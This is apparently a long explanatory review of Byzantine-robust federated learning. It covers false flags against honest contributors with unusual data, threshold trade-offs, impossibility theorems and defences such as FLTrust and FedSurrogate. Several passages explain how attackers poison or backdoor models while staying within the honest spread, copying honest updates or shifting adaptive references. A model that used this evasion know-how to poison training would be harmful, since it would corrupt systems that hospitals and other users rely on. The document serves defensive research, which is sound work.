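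Han and colleagues also assume that attacks are rare. They conclude that an always-on defence can lose more in ordinary rounds than it gains in the few rounds with an attack.

For a flag in a federation of organisations about which nothing else is known, the share of attackers to use is the share across all such federations. One malicious hospital among eight makes up 12.5% of its own federation, but most federations presumably have no malicious members. If one in 100 federations of eight had a single malicious member, 0.125% of all members would be malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues think attacks by members are unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

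### Flags that repeat

At a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest contributor has a 39.5% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 rounds if the flags are independent. In a federation of 20 honest members, about eight would be flagged, and about two of those would be flagged more than once.

If a contributor's flags were independent from round to round, repeated flags would be a good way to find attackers. In the earlier example, 1% of 1,000 contributors are attackers, and the detector flags 95% of attackers and 10% of honest contributors. Each flag multiplies the odds that a contributor is malicious by 9.5, so three flags in three rounds multiply them by 857 and raise the probability to 90%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate argument to the users of a computer system and analyses similar policies of waiting for further signals before acting on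 an alarm.

But honest contributors with unusual data tend to get flagged repeatedly, as F-Secure's live trial showed. Suppose 5% of honest contributors hold data so unusual that the server flags them every time, while it flags the others 5.3% of the time. The average false-positive rate is still 10%. After three rounds, about 8.6 attackers and 49.6 honest contributors have three flags. The probability that a contributor with three flags is malicious is then 15%, not the 90% it would be if flags were independent. After ten flags in ten rounds, it falls to 11%, because the server occasionally misses an attacker but always flags the unusual honest contributors.

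An operator who treats repeated flags as independent evidence will feel most certain that the honest contributors with the most unusual data are malicious.

### What exclusion costs

Some researchers think that wrongful flags matter little. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (2021) argues that a server should put catching all attackers ahead of sparing all honest contributors. The 2025 paper on learnable aggregation weights considers precision less critical when most contributors are honest. That view is reasonable if wrongful flags fall at random, because dropping 100 of 1,000 honest contributions would then increase the random error in the average by only about 5%.

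Measurements taken without an attack partly support this view. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 contributors holding heterogeneous data. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and at most half a percentage point lower with Multi-Krum and DnC, which both exclude contributions. It fell to 81.1% with Bulyan and to 46.9% with Krum, which keeps a single contribution. With the median, which excludes nobody, accuracy was 84.2%.

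In their attack experiments with plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of contributors lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 82.9%, and data poisoning by 0.1% lowered it to 85.1%. Krum and Bulyan lowered accuracy on that task more than the attacks did. On handwritten characters, however, model poisoning lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, which would justify a defence that sacrifices a fair amount of accuracy if such an attack were likely.

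How much FLAME lowers accuracy also depends on the task. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), using FLAME when there was no attack lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 58.9% on the sentiment of tweets and from 51.7% to 49.2% on photographs of fruit. When attackers enlarged their updates to plant a backdoor in the tweet model, the backdoor worked 23% of the time with FLAME and 99.5% without it. An operator training the tweet model with FLAME loses about seven points of accuracy in every run, but benefits from the protection only in runs that someone attacks.

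Average accuracy can hide a much larger loss on rare classes. Suppose only three of 100 hospitals treat a rare disease that accounts for 1% of the test cases. If the server excludes those three, the model may fail on every patient with the disease, but this lowers its accuracy by at most one percentage point. *BOBA* (2022) therefore reports the largest drop in recall for any class, where recall is the share of a class's examples that the model recognises. When contributors held different mixes of classes, models trained with Krum or the median failed completely on some classes. Models trained with Multi-Krum usually had good overall accuracy but still lost recall on certain classes.

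A server that takes the median can lose rare data without excluding anybody. If the three hospitals send 1 for some parameter and the other 97 send 0, the mean is 0.03 but the median is 0.

Attacks can also hurt rare classes, sometimes more than the defence does. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) measured performance on a rare class by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Plain averaging scored 0.722 without an attack and 0.030 under attack. A robust rule scored 0.393 under attack, recovering about half of the loss. An operator who expects attacks may therefore protect rare cases best by screening.

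When contributions come from people, filtering out unusual ones can be unfair. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues, who showed that standard robust methods can filter out honest contributors with statistically rare data, and that this especially affects minority groups. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), which studies a robust form of averaging, warns in its impact statement that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives, and calls the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness fundamental.

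Screening can work against a measure meant to help such groups. *q*-fair federated learning gives more influence to contributors for whom the model works badly by multiplying each update by the contributor's loss raised to the power *q*. With *q* = 1, a contributor with a loss of 2.0 has its update enlarged four times as much as one with a loss of 0.5. A server that checks the length of updates can then mistake the badly served contributor for an attacker who has scaled up an update. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a screening method that uses a small trusted data set to allow for this enlargement. In its tests, the method still rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the honest high-loss contributions.

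In small federations, wrongly excluding one participant removes a large part of the data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which examines real divisions of data between hospitals, points out that Krum cannot tolerate one faulty hospital among four. To preserve accuracy, some robust rules give more weight to hospitals with more patients. The limit on attackers then applies to their share of the data rather than their number, so a single hospital with more than half of all patients could decide the result, and a small hospital with unusual patients would have even less influence.

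The length of the penalty matters as much as the flag. In the defence by Bhaskar and colleagues, a flagged contributor keeps a reduced weight for several rounds. If the penalty lasts five rounds and 1% of honest contributors are flagged each round, an honest contributor has reduced weight about 5% of the time. If 10% are flagged, this rises to 41%. Islam et al. (2025) temporarily suspend suspects in *FairEquityFL*, a method for choosing contributors in networks of vehicles. They acknowledge that this makes participation less equal, but accept this for the sake of security.

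Permanent exclusion is far harsher. With a false-positive rate of 10% per round and independent flags, a server that barred contributors at their first flag would remove half of the honest ones within seven rounds. If unusual data makes a flag more likely, the server removes the contributors who hold it first, most of them in the opening rounds, before the model has learnt much from them.

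## Can a better threshold separate attackers from unusual honest contributors?

A threshold can sort contributions without error only if every malicious one scores worse than every honest one. When the scores overlap, every threshold misses some attackers or flags some honest contributors, and most do both. A better scoring method can reduce the overlap, but theoretical work since 2020 shows that in general no method can eliminate it when honest contributors hold different data.

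### What moving the threshold does

Suppose the abnormality scores of honest contributions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of malicious contributions have the same spread but average 2. In the last column of the table, honest contributors hold more varied data, so their scores have a standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged, similar data | Honest flagged, varied data |
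|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, from flagging nobody to flagging everybody. Changing the threshold only picks another point on this curve, so raising the curve itself requires a better score. The area under the curve is the chance that a random malicious contribution gets a more suspicious score than a random honest one, which is 92% here with similar data and 81% with varied data.

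When contributors' data are similar, an operator who accepts a false-positive rate of 2.3% catches half of the attackers. When the data are varied, keeping the same rate requires a threshold of 4, which catches only 2.3% of attackers. The detector then flags attackers no more often than honest contributors, so a flag doesn't help tell them apart.

The best threshold depends on how common attackers are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. With similar data, if 20% of contributions are malicious and both mistakes are equally harmful, the best threshold is about 1.7. At that threshold, the detector catches 62% of attackers and flags 4.5% of honest contributors. If only 1% of contributions are malicious, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and the detector catches about 10% of attackers. But if missing an attacker is then 99 times as harmful as wrongly excluding an honest contributor, the best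 threshold falls to 1. Operators rarely know the share of attackers, so they usually can't calculate the best threshold even if they know both curves exactly.

*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) uses tolerant thresholds in a system that trains an intrusion detector across ten simulated oilfield sites. Two servers compute a reference update from a small clean data set. They accept a site's update if it is at most 3.5 times as long as the reference and does not point too far away from it. In six rounds without an attack, honest updates were typically 1.22 times as long as the reference and never more than 2.07 times, so the length limit leaves a wide margin for unusual sites.

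Attackers can use that margin too. If the servers accept ten updates, and three are malicious and have the maximum length of 3.5 times the reference, those three can move the average by up to 3 × 3.5/10 = 1.05 times the reference's length. Shortening any longer update to the reference's length cuts this to 0.3 times, but it also shortens more than half of the honest updates.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the system against attackers who controlled three sites and knew the thresholds. Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over 15 classes of traffic, was 0.641 with their tolerant method and clipping, about 0.69 with Multi-Krum and 0.046 with plain averaging. Multi-Krum gave better protection, but it systematically excluded honest sites with unusual traffic, which the tolerant method did not do when its length limit was suitable. The methods differ in more than their tolerance, so the gap of 0.05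 is only a rough estimate of how much keeping the unusual sites lowers macro-F1.

### Staying within the honest spread

An attacker who knows the test can adjust their scores when the threshold moves, which the bell curves above don't account for. If the server accepts every value within two standard deviations of the mean, attackers who make up 10% of a round can shift the mean by up to 0.2 standard deviations without being flagged. If honest data become three times as varied, the possible shift also triples.

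*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) became the standard demonstration of this weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains that such attacks add a small but consistent bias, which is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates over many. *FLARE* (2025), which proposes a reputation system for contributors, still lists this weakness among the main faults of screening that assumes attackers are outliers.

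At the extreme, an attacker copies an honest contribution, as in the mimic attack described earlier. Both contributions get the same score, so every threshold accepts both or flags both. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits with five attackers among 25 contributors. When contributors held similar data, the model reached 90% accuracy with Krum and 93% with plain averaging. When they held different data, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum but stayed at 93% with plain averaging.

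In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the general point as a rule for backdoors: any screening that still lets the model learn will also let small enough deviations pass. The rule doesn't show that such small deviations can do harm, so they also tested 13 existing defences against attackers adapted to each one. The attackers broke all 13 with at most four malicious contributors out of 20, and sometimes only one. These attackers knew the defence, its settings and every honest update in the round, which is more than most real attackers would know.

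A threshold that adjusts itself to each round does not solve the problem, because attackers can influence the adjustment. Raynal and Troncoso tested a threshold based on how widely participants' updates differ, and malicious participants almost tripled it by increasing the differences. Attackers can also manipulate the reference that updates are compared with. When Aljumaily and colleagues used the previous round's average as the reference instead of clean data, adaptive attackers gradually shifted that average until the servers accepted malicious updates and rejected honest ones. Macro-F1 fell to 0.012.

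### Two games

Raynal and Troncoso argue that better tuning cannot help, because recognising every malicious update requires the same knowledge that people collaborate to obtain. They support this with two games like those used in cryptography, where a player has a precisely defined task and its "advantage" measures how reliably it wins, with 1 meaning that it always wins.

In the sorting game, a challenger prepares a harmless update and a malicious one and shows the player one of them. The player, who stands for an honest participant or the server, has to decide whether that update is harmless or malicious. The player can use their own data and any other information they have, such as the round's other updates.

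In the learning game, the player receives only its own data and must produce a model that performs almost as well, within a margin set in advance, as one trained on the full range of data for the task. Raynal and Troncoso define a player's learning potential as its advantage with everyone's data minus its advantage with its own data. A hospital with few patients has a high learning potential, while one whose records already cover the whole task has almost none.

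Their Theorem V.1 concerns tests that measure an update's distance from a reference. If a participant can use such a test to win the sorting game every time, it can also win the learning game every time, however small the margin. The proof sketch has three steps:

1. To choose a distance measure, a reference and a threshold that never fail, the participant must know which updates help with the task.
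2. It can therefore generate updates near the reference and keep those that its perfect test accepts.
3. It can build a good model from these updates without anyone's help.

A participant who can perfectly separate malicious updates from honest ones has no reason to collaborate, so any participant who benefits from collaborating must run some risk of accepting a malicious update.

Theorem VI.1 is a similar claim about tests that try out an update on held-out data, such as error-rate rejection. Under the theorem, a participant's advantage in sorting is proportional to its advantage in learning, so the participants who can test updates most accurately have the least to learn. For example, a participant with only pictures of zeros and ones can't tell whether an update damages the recognition of sevens, which it needs to learn from others.

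Raynal and Troncoso checked this with ten honest participants and handwritten digits, giving one participant more and more data. They counted an update as harmful if it did worse than the reference on the complete collection of digits. When the participant held an evenly drawn 10% of the training images, it wrongly accepted 36.9% of harmful updates with error-rate rejection and 31.5% with a method that compares losses. When it had images of only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. A server that tested updates on its own data faced the same trade-off. Deliberate attackers could presumably get more harmful updates past the test.

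### Slower attacks and slower learning

Raynal and Troncoso tested distance-based defences by training a digit recogniser with 20 participants, two of them malicious. The attackers tried to replace the model with one whose parameters were all zero. The defences were Multi-Krum, RoFL's limit on the length of updates, and self-centred clipping, in which participants exchange updates directly and each limits how far the others' updates can lie from its own.

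When participants held different data, the honest ones learnt nothing under attack with any of the three defences. With Multi-Krum, the attackers eventually took almost complete control. When the data were similar, the honest participants did learn, and the attack advanced more slowly. Raynal and Troncoso expect that it would eventually have succeeded, but they are extrapolating from the trend.

They then varied the threshold for self-centred clipping and trained for 50 epochs, once without an attack and once with one:

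| Threshold | Learning without an attack | Progress of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No gain in accuracy | Very slow |
| 1 | Some gain, short of the best accuracy | Partial control |
| 5 | Fast | Almost complete control just before the end |

None of the three values both allowed fast learning and stopped the attackers. However, the test covers only one defence and one task, and an untested value between 1 and 5 might still be a useful compromise.

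In a medical example, ten participants, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. The participants held similar data, so the defences did not have to deal with unusual honest contributors. With all three defences, the finished model answered "no diabetes" for every patient, so its recall for diabetes was zero. Its error rate was 32%, the share of test patients who had the disease. This matched the best result in the study that had proposed the application, so anyone who checked only the error rate would have concluded that the defences had worked.

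This result is stronger evidence against relying on error rates than evidence that the attackers did damage. A model that always answers "no" did as well as the best published one, so the published model may also have missed many patients.

A test on predicting steering angles for cars had a similar outcome. With one malicious car among 11, models trained with Multi-Krum and RoFL always predicted an angle of zero. The steering error was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study. Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 epochs instead of 3,000, which may explain part of the higher error, but probably not why the models always predicted zero.

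### How far the argument reaches

Theorem V.1 applies only to perfect sorting of attackers from honest contributors. It sets no limit on a test that catches 95% of attackers and flags 5% of honest contributors, and such a test could be very useful. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some risk of manipulation may be tolerable in advertising, for example, but not in health care or self-driving cars.

The proof also treats recognising a good update as equivalent to finding one. Raynal and Troncoso call the search in the second step inefficient. If we tried just two values for each of the digit recogniser's 1,663,370 parameters, the number of candidates would be about 500,000 digits long. A participant with a perfect test could therefore still need other people's updates.

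Theorem VI.1 has a related gap. Its proof sketch relies on data representative enough to estimate the error of every possible model, and such data would also be enough to train a good one. Testing a single update requires much less data. With 1,000 randomly drawn examples, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a server could easily notice a ten-point drop even if 1,000 examples were far too few to train the model. The theorem's conclusion is more convincing for an attacker who knows which cases the test data lack and does harm only on those.

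Partial filtering can also make an attack take longer. If attackers can move the model by at most the threshold in each round, reaching a target 30 units away takes at least 60 rounds with a threshold of 0.5 and at least six with a threshold of 5. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge this effect, but point out that a low threshold also slows honest learning and that attackers with limited time can choose a nearer target. Their calculation leaves out the honest contributors, who pull the model back in every round if the attack makes it worse on their own data. Honest contributors would resist a backdoor much less, because their data do not contain the trigger.

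Raynal and Troncoso did not test combinations of different kinds of defence, but expected them to face the same trade-off. Fenaux and colleagues have since reported better results from one combination. The server first removes strongly deviating updates with an outlier test. It then trains the new model briefly on a small clean data set, which tends to erase backdoors planted with small deviations. No backdoor survives both steps if the outlier test catches every deviation above some size and the clean training erases every backdoor whose deviation is below a larger size.

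Three versions of this defence, built on FLAME, Krum and a method called Multi-Metrics, withstood every attack that Fenaux and colleagues tried, including those by attackers with full information. However, they tested only backdoor attacks, and they conjecture but do not prove that the two ranges can overlap completely. The server also needs clean data, and in a typical test it had up to 2,000 examples, slightly fewer than the average contributor held. The outlier test can still exclude unusual honest contributors.

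The two games also give the player different information. In the sorting game, the player may see the other participants' updates, but in the learning game it has only its own data. Krum, for instance, judges each contribution by comparing it with the others in the round. Even if Krum sorted perfectly, the server would need the contributors' updates to do so and might be unable to learn the task alone. Theorem V.1 therefore doesn't establish what a server can do when it sees everything that contributors send.

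### An error floor that computing cannot remove

Another line of research, by Karimireddy and colleagues, does address that case. It starts from the problem described earlier, that a server can't distinguish an attacker from an honest contributor with unusual data.

For example, suppose ten contributors each report the best value of one parameter for their data. Eight report 0 and two report 5. The server knows that two of the ten are malicious, but two different explanations fit:

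- The two who reported 5 are attackers. The honest average is 0.
- The two who reported 5 are honest hospitals with unusual patients, and two of those who reported 0 are attackers. The honest average is (6 × 0 + 2 × 5)/8 = 1.25.

The server receives the same numbers either way, so it must give the same answer. If it chooses 0, it may be wrong by 1.25. The safest choice is 0.625, which is wrong by 0.625 in both cases. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of reasoning, with two learning problems that look identical to the server.

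Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training method, there are cases in which the remaining error is at least proportional to

(*f*/*n*) × *G*² / μ

Here *f*/*n* is the malicious share of contributors, and *G*² is an upper limit on how much honest gradients differ, measured as their average squared distance from the honest mean. The error is the gap between the finished model and the best possible one, measured on the honest contributors' data, and μ describes how sharply it rises as the model moves away from its best state. The error can fall to zero only if there are no attackers or if honest gradients don't differ.

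Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found that this formula can be uninformative, because in many ordinary problems the differences between honest gradients have no fixed limit. They allow the differences to grow with the length of the average honest gradient:

average squared difference ≤ *G*² + *B*² × (length of the average honest gradient)²

With this condition, no method can guarantee a useful result unless *f*/*n* is below 1/(2 + *B*²), and in the worst case the error is at least

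(1/8μ) × *f* / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*) × *G*²

With 100 contributors, *G*² = 4, μ = 1 and *B* = 0, the floor is 0.06 for 10 attackers and 0.17 for 20. If *B*² is 2 instead, the floor rises to 0.08 for 10 attackers and 0.5 for 20, and there is no guarantee with 25, so an honest majority is not always enough. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) still treats this limit as the standing result and studies how differences between contributors change during training.

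The server lacks information, not processing time, so more computing doesn't lower the error floor. In the example with ten contributors, repeating the round a thousand times would produce the same ten numbers and the same two explanations. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) shows this effect in a formula that splits the limit on the error into a part that shrinks by a fixed proportion with every training step and a part that stays constant. If the first part starts at 10 and shrinks by 10% per step, and the second is 0.5, the total is about 4.0 after ten steps, 0.55 after 50 and 0.50 after 100, and further steps barely reduce it.

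Larger batches reduce only random variation, as they do with Krum. The same is true of momentum, in which contributors send a running average of their recent gradients. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that momentum removes the part of the error floor caused by random sampling, but not the part caused by differences between contributors' data. Their upper and lower bounds match apart from constant factors, so a better analysis of the same methods could not prove a much lower floor.

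These are worst-case results, and an actual federation may do much better. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple regression model with seven honest contributors and three attackers. Each honest contributor held a single, different data point, but a robust method succeeded under four kinds of attack. The floor also falls as the share of attackers falls. In the example with *B* = 0, it is about 125 times lower when 0.1% of contributors are malicious than when 10% are.

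Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the floor. If a model is large enough to fit every honest contributor's data, all honest gradients shrink to zero as the model approaches its best state, which makes *G* zero. Honest contributors then increasingly agree, and attackers become easier to spot. The researchers consider this realistic for modern neural networks, but their proof also requires *B*² to be less than 1/(60*c* × *f*/*n*), where *c* depends on the aggregation rule. With *c* = 1 and 10% of contributors malicious, the typical difference between an honest gradient and the honest average must be less than about 41% of the average's length. No model, however large, can fit contributors who give contradictory answers to the same input, such as two phone users who finish the same sentence differently.

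These proofs do not cover a server that has trustworthy data of its own, and Ruan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that judge contributors against such data. In the example with ten contributors, the server could learn from reliable records of a few unusual patients that 5 is a plausible value, which it could not learn by applying any threshold to the ten numbers.

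## What reduces the harm done by false flags?

No threshold reliably separates attackers from unusual honest contributors, so an operator has to limit the harm from mistakes. The server can screen contributions only when a round looks suspicious, recheck suspects before acting, reduce their influence instead of removing them, or use evidence from outside the round.

### Screening only on suspicion

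Han and colleagues designed a defence that skips its outlier test in most rounds. The server first runs a history check, comparing each contributor's new model with the previous shared model and with the model that contributor sent last time. If every cosine similarity is at least 0.5, the server averages all the contributions as usual. Otherwise, it runs the outlier test on the whole round.

The outlier test measures each model's distance from the previous shared model and excludes every contributor whose distance exceeds μ + λσ, where μ is the mean distance and σ the standard deviation. Han and colleagues present this as the three-sigma rule, but they usually set λ to 0.5, which worked best with four attackers among ten contributors.

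If six honest models lie at distance 1 and four malicious ones at distance 10, the mean and the standard deviation are both about 4.6. The threshold is the mean plus λ standard deviations. With λ = 0.5 it is 6.9, which excludes exactly the four attackers. With λ = 3 it is 18.5, and the attackers pass because their own distances inflate the standard deviation. Among ten contributors, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a true three-sigma rule would never flag anyone.

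In a round without an attack, the low setting would wrongly exclude 31% of honest contributors if their distances follow a bell curve, because that share lies more than half a standard deviation above the mean. The history check keeps this from happening in every such round. If the check raised a false alarm in 7% of them, the average false-positive rate would be about 2%.

With ten contributors, four of them malicious, the history check judged at least 93% of rounds correctly for every task and attack in the test. The errors include both missed attacks and false alarms, which Han and colleagues don't report separately. They also report minimal loss of accuracy over 100 rounds of training with attacks in only some rounds. Their conclusion that the method doesn't disturb training when nobody attacks depends on the unreported rate of false alarms.

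The check is also easy to pass. It compares whole models instead of updates, and one round of training usually changes a model only slightly. In the single layer that the server examines, an update must be at least 87% as long as the previous shared model, whatever its direction, to bring the similarity between the old and new models below 0.5. If the model has length 10 and honest updates have length 1, an attacker can send an update of length 1 in the most harmful direction without causing an alarm. Three of the four attacks in the tests were much cruder: they sent random values, sent only zeros, or tried to replace the shared model.

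If the history check misses an attack, the outlier test doesn't run. If the history check detects 93% of attacked rounds and the outlier test catches 95% of the attackers in those rounds, the server catches 88% of attackers overall. In the missed rounds, the poisoned updates enter the average unscreened and become part of the next round's reference.

The saving in computation depends on what the server would otherwise run:

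average cost = cost of history check + *q* × cost of full screening

where *q* is the share of rounds with an alarm. Suppose there are 1,000 contributors and the full screening compares every pair, which takes about 1.5 million operations per parameter. The history check takes about 6,000. With *q* = 5%, the average is 6,000 + 0.05 × 1,500,000 = 81,000, or 5.4% of the cost of screening every round. With ten contributors, the average is 49% of that cost.

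Han and colleagues' outlier test takes about half as many operations as the history check, so the history check saves no screening time in their design. It does reduce the time needed for their zero-knowledge proofs. For a small image network, proving the history check took 12 seconds and proving the outlier test took 21, so the average at *q* = 5% is about 13 seconds, compared with 33 for always proving both.

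Alarms may be much more common in large rounds, because a single contributor is enough to cause an alarm. If 0.1% of honest contributions fall below the limit by chance, an alarm occurs in 1% of rounds with ten contributors, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. An attacker can also cause alarms to get honest contributors excluded.

In February 2026, seven of the eight authors presented the method at a security workshop under the name CustodianFL. The workshop paper by Han and colleagues has the same title, the same two stages and largely the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation. It mainly adds a variant against attackers who know the defence. Contributors receive the shared model, so an attacker can adjust its own model to resemble it. In the variant, the server instead uses Krum to select half of the current contributions and averages them to form a reference. It also examines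 all the parameters rather than one layer.

Krum compares every pair of contributions, and the variant runs it in every round, which removes most of the saving. In tests with 40% attackers, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. The paper gives no details of how the attackers adapted.

### Looking again before excluding

FedSurrogate, the defence by Abacha and colleagues, gives suspects a second hearing and keeps part of the contribution even from those it condemns. In each round, the server does the following:

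1. It computes how much the contributors' updates differ in direction within each layer, and selects the five layers where they differ most.
2. It clusters the contributors on those layers with HDBSCAN. The largest group, which must contain a majority, is trusted, and everyone else is a suspect.
3. It scores every contributor on a fixed set of middle and late layers and averages the scores over all rounds so far. Trusted contributors with unusually high scores become suspects, and suspects with low scores are cleared.
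4. In the models of the remaining suspects, it replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted or cleared contributor.
5. It averages all the models, giving trusted ones a weight of 1, cleared ones 0.7 and repaired ones 0.3.

The third step scores each contributor by the cosine similarity between the average update and the contributor's update minus that average. If the average is (1, 0), an update of (2, 0.5) differs from it by (1, 0.5) and scores 0.89, while an update of (0.8, −0.3) differs by (−0.2, −0.3) and scores −0.55. The server then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Abacha and colleagues describe high scores as a sign of honesty, but their rules clear contributors with low scores.

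This may work because of the experimental set-up. The attackers trained longer in each round than honest contributors, so the attackers' updates probably extended further along the average direction. If so, the score partly measures training length, and it might clear an attacker who trained as briefly as everyone else.

Checking suspects a second time helped in these tests. When Abacha and colleagues raised the cut-off for clearing suspects from 0.1 to 0.4, the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 24.7% to 3.7%, and the server still caught 99.8% of attackers. Clearing suspects also added 1.56 percentage points of accuracy, more than any other component. Averaged over the three main backdoor attacks, the final model was 87.7% accurate with FedSurrogate, 83.3% with FLAME and 90.1% with plain averaging. The backdoor worked 1.8% of the time with FedSurrogate and 81.9% with plain averaging.

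FedSurrogate's rule for clearing suspects suits rounds that contain attackers. The cut-off never exceeds the suspects' median score, so the server can clear only about half of them. If clustering leaves five honest and four malicious suspects, clearing the five with the lowest scores can separate the two groups perfectly. But if all nine are honest, at least four stay flagged unless scores are tied, which is a false-positive rate of at least 20% in a federation of 20 honest contributors. The published tests all include attackers, so they don't show how often this happens.

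Repairing a wrongly flagged model does less harm to an honest contributor than excluding it would. With 11 trusted, five cleared and four repaired models, the weights add up to 15.7, and each repaired model makes up 1.9% of the average, compared with 5% under equal weighting. But the server discards the five layers in which contributors disagree most, and these may hold much of what the model could learn only from an unusual hospital.

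Keeping the other layers also lets a flagged attacker distort the model, because FedSurrogate does not limit the magnitude of the updates to them. The attacker can shift the average of those layers by any amount by sending an update about 52 times as large. Abacha and colleagues tested only backdoor attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to keep working, and not attacks meant to ruin it.

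The method also becomes less effective as attackers approach a majority. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% attackers, but rose to 15% with 40% and to 75% with 45%. Averaging the scores also works only if contributors return. Comparing every pair in every layer takes no less computation than older clustering methods.

### Limiting influence instead of excluding

A server that limits every contribution in the same way doesn't have to decide who is malicious. Norm clipping, which is also part of FLAME, shortens any update that exceeds a set length. An honest hospital with an unusually long update loses some influence but still moves the model in its own direction. An attacker's shortened update also still moves the model, so ten attackers among 100 contributors can together move the average by up to a tenth of the limit in every round.

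Centred clipping limits the distance from the previous round's combined update instead of the distance from zero. Zhang and colleagues give the rule as

new *v* = *v* + (1/*n*) × sum of (*x*ᵢ − *v*) × min(1, τ/|*x*ᵢ − *v*|)

where *v* is the combined update, *x*ᵢ is what contributor *i* sends and τ is the limit. Take the example from the beginning, in which four honest contributors send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 and an attacker sends −24. If the previous result was 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the honest values count in full and the attacker's counts as 0.5. The new result is 1.0 + (−0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5)/5 = 0.9. A limit of 1.2 on length let the same attacker lower the result to 0.56. Centred clipping can use a tighter limit when honest updates lie closer to the previous result than to zero. However, attackers can shift the reference a little in each round.

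With graded weights, the server still flags contributions but reduces their influence instead of excluding them. In the earlier invented round of 100 contributions, the server flagged eight of ten attackers and nine of 90 honest contributors. The table compares ways to handle the flagged contributions.

| Treatment of flagged contributions | Attackers' share of the average | Wrongly flagged contributors' share |
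|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Weight of 0.3 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Exclusion | 2.4% | 0% |

Reducing the weight of flagged updates instead of excluding them preserves about a third of what the nine honest contributors would have added, but it doubles the attackers' remaining influence. It also requires a limit on the length of each update, since an attacker who expects a weight of 0.3 can multiply its update by 3.3 to cancel the reduction.

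The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows how much poisoning such methods fail to stop. The table gives their averages for handwritten digits, with heterogeneous data and one training step per round (FedSGD). The last two columns cover label-flipping and backdoor attacks.

| Method | Accuracy under model poisoning (%) | Accuracy under data poisoning (%) | Success of data poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
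| Plain averaging | 47.0 | 94.7 | 62.5 |
| Norm clipping | 61.8 | 95.0 | 65.0 |
| Centred clipping | 46.8 | 91.0 | 53.2 |
| Median | 52.3 | 74.9 | 39.3 |
| FLAME | 55.0 | 88.5 | 30.3 |
| FoolsGold | 81.1 | 62.4 | 21.7 |
| FLTrust | 88.3 | 89.5 | 20.4 |

Norm clipping helped against manipulated updates but not against poisoned data, which can produce updates of ordinary length. The median made data poisoning less successful but lowered accuracy by 20 points. Plain averaging kept 94.7% accuracy under the same attacks, so most of that drop probably came from the median itself. FoolsGold reduced accuracy even further. Centred clipping had little effect in either test, although its designers intended it for contributors who send running averages of their gradients.

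### Evidence from a clean data set

FLTrust, which did best against both kinds of attack, uses a small clean data set that no contributor supplied. In each round, the server trains the shared model on this data and uses the resulting update as a reference. Each contributor gets a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server rescales every update to the reference's length and averages them, weighted by trust score.

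Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and three contributors send (2, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−3, 0). Their scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. Rescaling changes the first to (1, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, so the weighted average is (1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8))/1.6 = (0.85, 0.30). The third contributor has no influence because its score is 0. The server needs only one extra training run and one comparison per contributor, and it doesn't need a majority of contributors to be honest.

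How well FLTrust works depends on where the server's clean data come from. An app maker could pay testers to produce examples, and a group of hospitals could ask some patients for permission to share their scans, but neither group would represent everyone. Even a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of missing a class that makes up 1% of the data, though with 500 examples the chance falls below 1%. In the benchmark, the server's data followed the same distribution as the contributors' data. Zhang and colleagues name this as a reason for FLTrust's success, so its 88.3% is a best case.

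In the earlier example, a hospital with rare cases sends (0.2, 0.98), an attacker sends (0.3, 0.95) and most contributors send (1, 0). If the clean data are biased and contain no rare cases, so that the reference is (1, 0), the hospital gets a trust score of only 0.20 and the attacker gets 0.30. If the clean data contain enough rare cases to make the reference (0.7, 0.7), the hospital's score rises to 0.83 and the attacker's to 0.89. Better data restore the hospital's influence but do not distinguish it from an attacker who sends a similar update.

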